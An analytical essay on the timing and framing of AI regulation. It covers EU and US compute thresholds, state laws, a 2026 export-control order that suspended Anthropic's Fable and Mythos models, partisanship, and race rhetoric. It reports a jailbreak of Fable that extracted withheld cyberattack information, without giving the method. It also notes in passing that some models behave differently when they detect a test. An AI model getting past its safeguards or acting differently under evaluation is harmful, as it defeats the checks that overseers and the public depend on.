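President Biden's October 2023 order on AI was an early attempt to regulate models by their size. Its reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, a level no publicly known model had reached. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

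Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. It was also a fair guide to ability at the time. But developers then learned to build equally able models with less computation. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each one. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One of the most talked-about models of early 2025 was therefore at about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

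The American threshold ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, before anyone could learn much from it. The European threshold is still in place, and the law allows the Commission to change the number or designate a model that falls below it. According to ComplexDiscovery, lawmakers kept the planned start date of 2 August 2026 for the AI Office's full enforcement role when they postponed other parts of the Act.

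EU lawmakers postponed the oldest part of the AI Act, its duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. The Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under an agreement described in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The law firm Cooley notes that the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

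The delay came partly because companies did not yet have technical standards and guidelines on how to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU had passed the duties and left the details for later. That can work if the details arrive on time. When they don't, companies that prepared early have wasted some of their money, and others learn that a European deadline may move.

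Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission and has since left, has said that the final law may have set the regulatory bar too high and that it gives companies too little legal certainty. He knows the text better than almost any other critic, though he may also prefer his own draft to the version politicians amended. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), also argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real, and says that the EU only gained time by delaying the requirements.

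Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate unlawfully in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He was in effect betting that they would probably fix it. But businesses, consumer groups and legislators could not agree on amendments, so in an August 2025 special session legislators only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. A long gap between passing a law and applying it gives people time to fix it, but also lets them put off resolving their disagreements.

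These cases suggest that an official shouldn't assume a law will probably be fixed just because everyone agrees it needs fixing. They don't prove that Europe and Colorado should have waited, because a postponed law does less damage than a bad one in force, and it leaves the government with a text to amend.

### The argument that policy is already late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for acting sooner. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He welcomes politicians' growing interest in AI but worries that their early actions are "at least a year out of step" with its progress.

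Amodei himself had favoured waiting. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says a company that fixes its requirements in advance is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that turn out to matter very little, and to discover that it left out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping that the evidence would help lawmakers write better-targeted rules later.

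Amodei thinks the time for those rules has come. His main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He proposes that every model above a compute threshold should have to undergo testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He also believes that a policy window is open, because the risks are visible, the public is worried and politicians are unusually willing to listen.

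The year's lag is only Amodei's impression. Fast progress makes a year of waiting more dangerous, but it also means that a rule written today may fit badly in a year. Amodei's proposal deals with this by limiting the government's power to four dangers and putting off harsher measures until there is evidence for them. But a power to block models would probably last, which is why Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, had grown wary of licences two years earlier. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. David Sacks has accused it of stoking fear to get rules that suit it, and a large company can afford tests that a small rival can't. But the law would also let the government block Anthropic's own products.

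### California's second attempt

California provides a rough test of whether waiting improves a law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down their models, hire independent auditors every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared it would lock in requirements too early.

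Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much of what the report recommended.

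SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047. It does not require audits or a built-in shutdown, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Large developers must follow the safety plans they publish and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law does not fix the flaw Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which legislators kept even though DeepSeek had released its cheaply trained models eight months earlier. Its main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it reaches small developers even less than SB 1047 would have.

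Whether SB 53 is an improvement therefore depends on what someone counts as harm. Someone worried about lost innovation will think the year's delay was worthwhile, while someone worried about catastrophe got a weaker law a year later, although it attracted much less opposition and could spread more easily. New York and Illinois have since passed related laws, with Anthropic's support. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

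Waiting was also risky. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, but if it had survived, SB 53 might never have passed. The opportunity to regulate remained in this case, but one case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The federal government's fastest intervention in AI took about a day. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on AI security, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first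 test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warned senior officials that his researchers had jailbroken Fable, getting it to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Amodei argued with officials over several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. A source familiar with Amodei's company said the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

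On Friday afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

#### The government's reasons

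Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks later said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, another White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this suspicion.

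The legal basis was also shaky. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Such letters usually concern sales to particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The department had treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and someone who sends a question to Fable never receives the model itself. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

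In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department's authority was at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House had passed a bill that January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members doubted whether existing law covered it.

#### Effects and lifting

The shutdown affected people who had no part in the dispute. A British member of Parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. French politicians cited the order as a reason to stop depending on American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that this was awkward for the administration, which had a programme for selling American AI systems to allies. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now tell the government less about their models.

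On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

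#### Error or leverage

Critics see the order as a hasty mistake. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. If the order was meant to keep a unique hacking tool from foreigners, the government had not identified one. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking it to "Free Fable".

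The government's best reply is that the small gap the jailbreak exposed in Fable's filters could have been a sign of larger ones. Those filters kept the public from using the hacking skills of Mythos, which other companies' models did not have, and officials could not know on a Friday afternoon how far the gap went. Anthropic answers that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got only into that margin. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A few days of testing could probably have settled the question without a shutdown.

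On the other reading, the government used the order to put pressure on Anthropic, and it worked. Anthropic was refusing to act before the order, by Sacks's account, but within three weeks it had strengthened its filters and promised closer cooperation. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the government. The terms of Fable's return also suggest that the government used export law mainly to apply pressure. The order concerned foreign nationals, yet Fable came back worldwide, and Axios could not establish what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out.

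How much the pressure achieved depends on what Anthropic would have done anyway. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and Amodei had publicly asked for mandatory testing only days before the letter. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo, with a promise of closer cooperation. He also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle the dispute. The new promises are voluntary, so the company could drop them.

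The evidence partly supports both readings. The order probably won concessions, or at least won them sooner, but its technical basis was weak and it did users considerable harm. It also raised suspicions of favouritism. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop. If officials use this kind of pressure again, companies and allies will trust their stated reasons less.

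The department could undo its mistake alone and did so in under three weeks, whereas Colorado's legislators needed 15 months to change a date. But the lack of a set process had made the order easy to issue as well as easy to lift. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He called Biden's proposed rules flawed and too complex but credited them with being predictable. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions, which would make an order like this one slower to issue and harder to abuse.

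### Making mistakes easier to repair

Four tools can raise the chance of repair without leaving everything to one department's discretion.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless its supporters find the votes to keep it, which reverses the usual advantage of laws already in force. Sunset clauses can fail because renewal becomes a habit. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending some of them until 2020. A good rule can also expire by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget.

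The timing example shows how much harm such accidents can do. Suppose a sunset clause raises the chance of repairing a bad rule from 0.2 to 0.8, but also creates a 0.4 chance that a good rule disappears after its first year. A good rule is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 instead of 50, and acting now is worth 27.6. That is still much better than the 16.4 without the clause, but an official who considered only the clause's effect on bad rules would expect 35.6. A longer period before expiry reduces the risk to good rules but keeps bad ones in force longer.

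An adjustable threshold lets an agency change the number without a new law. The European Commission can do this with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while in California a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The agency may be too slow or too timid to use the power, or may raise the threshold because companies lobby for it. Frequent changes also make it hard for developers to plan. Adjusting the number doesn't help if the amount of computation used to train a model no longer indicates how dangerous it is.

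Starting with reporting duties, as SB 53 does, burdens companies little and gives legislators evidence for a stricter law. This approach fails if no one reads the reports, or if legislators assume that reporting is enough. Companies also know more about their models than they have to report. When Amodei argued that it was time for stricter rules, he cited Mythos Preview as evidence, not anything a developer had reported under a state law. Someone drafting a reporting duty should name the office that will read the reports and set a date for it to say whether they justify further rules.

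A triggered rule takes effect only when a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability. It avoids burdening harmless models and lets legislators agree on a response before they know whose product it will affect. After the June order, an administration official said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, which is a crude trigger. The main weakness is the test. Evaluators may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find later, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the test comes only after release, the rule may take effect too late.

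People can also disagree about whether the trigger has been met. In June there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that Amazon found would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own products it could affect, so officials should have independent evaluators check the scheme before they write it into a rule.

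## Arguing for a policy without causing backlash, a race or false reassurance

An official can pick a good policy and a good moment and still do harm by the way they argue for it. They might tie the policy to one party, so that the other rejects it. They might also encourage rival governments to speed up their own AI development, or persuade people that the danger has already been dealt with.

### How an issue becomes partisan

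Few voters or legislators have time to study AI testing, so they look at who supports a proposal, a signal that political scientists call a party cue. An issue usually becomes partisan in stages. A few prominent members of one party take it up, and members of the other find that attacking it pleases their supporters. Reporters start to describe the issue by who is for and against it, and people with no opinion adopt their party's. From then on, a legislator who sides with the other party risks losing a primary, whatever the policy's merits.

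In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told some of them which party in Congress backed it. Liberal students supported even the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservative students supported even the generous one if Republicans did. Both groups denied that the party had influenced them. But the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that people responded to a policy's details at least as much as to which party backed it when they were given plenty of detail, which seldom happens with AI rules.

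People in AI policy worry that their issue will become partisan, as climate change did. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that global warming was already having effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about four in ten Republicans did, even though the scientific evidence had become stronger.

Getting one party's enthusiastic support can still be worth it. Suppose an AI testing bill that isn't associated with either party has a 35% chance of passing in any Congress. If the Democrats adopt it as their own, the chance rises to 60% when they control Congress and falls to 5% when they don't. Their adopting it then improves the bill's chances only if they have more than about a 55% chance of controlling Congress. The threshold should be even higher, because a law that one party passed alone is an obvious target for repeal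 by the other.

### AI in the polls

American voters are much less divided over AI than over climate change. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

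Support for regulating AI has grown. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for more regulation had risen from 60% to 66% in ten months, with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favor. Navigator leans Democratic, but Rasmussen, which leans Republican, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

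Democrats and Republicans differ more about how fast AI is developing and about China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, but the parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which many people, especially Trump voters, prioritised keeping ahead of countries such as China.

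Voters have not settled on which party they trust more to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost level, and 39% of adults trusted neither.

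Politicians are further apart than voters on at least one question. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, although the scores as a whole did not divide neatly by party (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Since voters take cues from their party's politicians, this gap may be a better early warning of a partisan split than polls of voters. An official who briefs both parties can reasonably start with human control of AI, which supporters of both rank highly, and keep the argument about electricity bills separate.

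### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service to fund the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife. The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), argued that this network was putting the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of the policy agenda, which might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

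Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, complained more specifically that licences for AI developers would suit only a few companies and entrench them further. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated both points.

Other outlets soon retold the story to suit their readers. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the funder as "left-wing billionaire-backed", although Raji's complaint about monopoly is common on the left. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) tied several new policy groups to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Later, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked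 nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, said it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

The practical consequences of the Politico article are hard to find. President Biden signed his order on AI 17 days later with its reporting threshold intact, and Horizon kept placing fellows. But the coverage probably left opponents with a lasting, ready-made accusation. They can point to who pays a fellow's salary instead of answering the fellow's argument. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic stokes fear to get convenient rules has the same form, as does the reported reason for Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, though nobody has traced either to the 2023 coverage.

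Stretton's objection would hold even if every fellow behaved perfectly, because a senator's office cannot easily tell whether an adviser's view comes from the evidence or from the funder. Fellows can reduce the problem by telling the office who pays them, naming the funder in their public biographies, and not working on any bill the funder is lobbying for. If they don't disclose the funding and a reporter finds out, even an ordinary arrangement looks like a secret attempt to influence policy.

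### Campaign money in 2026

The November 2026 midterms were the first general election in which AI groups spent heavily on both sides. They spent through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million. Of that, groups that want tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million, more than the groups that want light regulation.

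| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states' | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
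| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a political liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

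In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the group's other general-election money went to safe seats. White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that backing near-certain winners earns a group their loyalty and improves its win rate, so its victories are weak evidence of its influence on voters.

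None of these results shows that AI decided the election. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a wave year, as Gage points out, and nine of the ten candidates in the table's last row were Republicans. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living. Local votes on data centres, of which the industry lost 40 of 41, are clearer evidence of AI's own unpopularity.

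The campaign did push the parties apart. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran advertisements against technology or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Rouhandeh found that by late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while sceptical groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First had tried to build support for safety rules in both parties, but most of the Republicans it chose will not be in Congress.

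Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, but President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If a committee aide turns an AI testing bill into a Democratic campaign issue, it may therefore pass the House but not become law. Career officials have a further reason to stay out of campaigns, since federal law bars them from political activity on duty. They may donate in their own time, but larger donations are public, so a future employer can look them up.

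### The Flynn campaign

A campaign four years earlier had made such fears seem exaggerated. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI governance and pandemic preparedness, ran for Congress in Oregon with support from effective altruists. A super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help him in the Democratic primary. He came second, with about half as many votes as the winner, Andrea Salinas.

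Some effective altruists were reassured that concern for humanity's long-term future had not become a partisan issue after Flynn's campaign. They considered the campaign among the riskiest things the movement had tried, because it was a costly run by a Democrat with money from major Democratic donors. They concluded that most people do not find the wish to do good very polarising. They also acknowledged that the test was limited, because Flynn lost the primary and no Republican ever had to run against him.

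Flynn also campaigned mainly on pandemics, and hardly any voters had a view on AI regulation before ChatGPT. The summer of 2022 was too early to judge the campaign harmless, because the damage from his main backer, Bankman-Fried, came later. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, a jury convicted him of fraud the next year, and critics of effective altruism have cited him ever since.

Bores's race is a better guide to present conditions. Like Flynn's, it was an expensive Democratic primary that the safety candidate lost, but this time opponents spent millions because of the candidate's position on AI. Four months later, most Republican voters still wanted more regulation. The Flynn optimists were probably right that voters don't turn against a cause just because one party's donors like it. They had less reason to be confident about politicians, who notice who paid for the advertisements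 against them.

### Talk of a race

An official who wants a government to pay attention to AI may say that it will decide who dominates the world and that a rival is close to having it. If ministers believe this, they spend more and drop precautions that take time. The rival sees the spending, or hears about the warning, and does the same. The first government then takes the rival's reaction as proof that the warning was right. If the warning is true, this is an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information, but a false warning can have the same effect.

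Suppose a government gets 10 units if it and its rival both take time to test their AI, 8 if only it hurries, 3 if both hurry, and 0 if only the rival hurries. If it thinks the rival has a 70% chance of being careful, being careful is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and hurrying is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, so it takes its time. At 50%, being careful is worth 5 and hurrying is worth 5.5, so it hurries. The break-even point is 60%, so a briefing that makes the rival sound slightly more reckless can change the decision. Calling the technology decisive is worse, because it makes hurrying while the rival is careful seem more valuable. If that outcome is worth 12 units instead of 8, hurrying is the better choice however likely the rival is to be careful.

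*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a related result from a mathematical model of teams that can skip safety work to finish sooner. In the model, the danger grew as the teams learned more about one another's progress. A historical example of a false alarm is the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that John F. Kennedy campaigned on in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

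American officials have talked about an AI race more and more openly since 2023. In his October 2023 executive order, President Biden called for American leadership in AI but dealt mostly with safety and trust. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Vice President J. D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". In an executive order that November, it compared a government programme for AI in science to the Manhattan Project.

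This language probably didn't start the race. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first broad American chip controls came in 2022, and after ChatGPT, companies everywhere saw how much money they might make. Chinese leaders can also see export controls and data centres for themselves, so a speech adds little to what they know. On this view, an official who avoids the word "race" gives up a persuasive argument without slowing anyone down.

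The effect on safety policy at home is easier to see. When Trump abandoned the stricter draft of his AI security order in May 2026, he said he was protecting the American lead. Complaints from companies probably mattered too, but the race was a more respectable reason to give.

Some officials defend safety work by pointing to the race with China. Senator Ted Budd, for example, argued that CAISI should keep publishing because it had exposed flaws in DeepSeek's models. This gave CAISI a Republican defender, but his argument is a much stronger reason to test Chinese models than American ones. If a minister supports a testing programme only because it helps beat China, the programme risks losing that support as soon as a test delays an American release. An official can avoid both problems by reporting the gap between Chinese and American models as a measurement. A minister can use "Their best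 models have been about seven months behind ours" for planning, and it is less likely to cause panic than "we could lose".

### Details that help an attacker

A warning can also be dangerous because of the information it reveals. An official who wants a committee to take biological weapons seriously might describe in open session which AI model would help an attacker most, and with which step. An attacker could use those details more easily than the committee could.

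In *Import AI 410*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Clark describes a safer way to publish such a finding. Researchers wrote 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The researchers released the scores but shared the questions only with organisations with a record of AI safety work. They said this was to keep the questions out of training data, though Clark suspected the larger reason was the danger of the material.

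Legislators need to know how an AI model's score compares with experts' scores, but they don't need to see the test questions. Withholding the questions means outsiders have to take the score on trust, which people also complain about with the government's classified tests. An official can partly address this complaint by letting a few independent specialists see the material and say publicly whether the summary is fair.

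### False reassurance

A safety measure can mislead people even if everything its sponsors say about it is true. A government announces a voluntary commitment, a test result or a new institute, and news reports cover its purpose more than its limits. Legislators turn to other subjects, and when someone later proposes a law, companies can reply that a system is already in place.

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year, and Congress has a 40% chance of passing a law that would cut it to 0.5%. The expected risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8%. A voluntary scheme would cut the risk to 0.9% without a law, but if it halves the chance of a law to 20%, the expected risk rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82%. The scheme does harm if it pushes the chance of a law below 25%, and helps if the chance stays above that.

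A British announcement about AI testing in 2023 created a misleading impression. That October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government would not rush to regulate AI, and announced an institute to test it. A week later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute pre-release access to their models. For five months, anyone who relied on the summit announcement would have thought the testing was under way.

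The defence of such measures is that they have to start somewhere. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This would probably have taken longer without the agreement and the institute. It is also unclear whether the announcement kept Britain from passing a law. Sunak left office in July 2024 without passing one, but even before the summit he had been against hurrying. The case shows that testing can lag behind the promise of it, but nobody has shown that people took fewer precautions because of the promise.

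Companies have a similar record on their promises to the White House. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The companies averaged 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights from theft. Some may do more than they disclose, especially about security, so the scores are better evidence of what the public can verify than of what companies do.

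In his newsletter essay, Clark explains that commitments come out weak because a company can assign far more people to the negotiation than a minister can and knows much more about the technology. Even if the minister succeeds, critics will accuse them of serving corporate interests. Clark still treats such measures as worth having. His essay ends with an imaginary AI expert thanking a policymaker for taking every available step and calling those steps the minimum needed to buy time.

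An official who sees a measure as a way to buy time should say so when announcing it. A testing institute could say, for instance, "We spent ten days checking whether this model helps with chemical weapons. We did not check whether it can evade human control, and the company could have refused the test." Statements like this make the achievement sound smaller, and press officers dislike them. But legislators who read them will know what is left to do, and the company can't honestly quote them as proof that its model is safe.

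### Warning a busy minister

Clark's essay is mainly about how AI warnings sound to policymakers. He imagines a senior policymaker who starts the day thinking about a war in Europe, inflation and a collision between the United States and China, then gets a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. An earnest young person with a PhD then says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it now. Clark writes that people with these views often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound".

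Even a policymaker who believes a warning about AI will find it hard to act. Their staff are overworked, so time spent on AI is taken from other issues voters care about, such as medical problems. The experts they consult contradict one another. Export controls anger an industry, a new institute takes money from other deserving causes, and a law uses up political favours and invites years of hostile scrutiny. If the policy works, it prevents a disaster that most people never expected.

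The scene is imaginary, and Clark co-founded a company that gives such warnings itself, so the scene isn't evidence of how ministers usually react. Warnings have also become more familiar since he wrote it. In the Politico poll that Goddard summarises, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, though respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk. A minister in 2026 is less likely to find the fear bizarre, and may be more interested in what the country would have to give up to act on it.

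Officials may still be tempted to understate what they believe. Suppose a frank warning has a 30% chance of persuading a minister to adopt a measure worth 100 units, while a milder case about reliability has an 80% chance of getting one worth 25. The expected value of frankness is 30 units, and that of understatement is 20. But if a minister who rejects the frank warning also stops listening to the official on smaller matters, which loses 15 units, the value of frankness falls to 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 15 = 19.5, slightly less than understatement. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much a failed warning weakens later ones. It can also weaken warnings from colleagues, because a minister who has dismissed one AI specialist as a crank may not meet the next.

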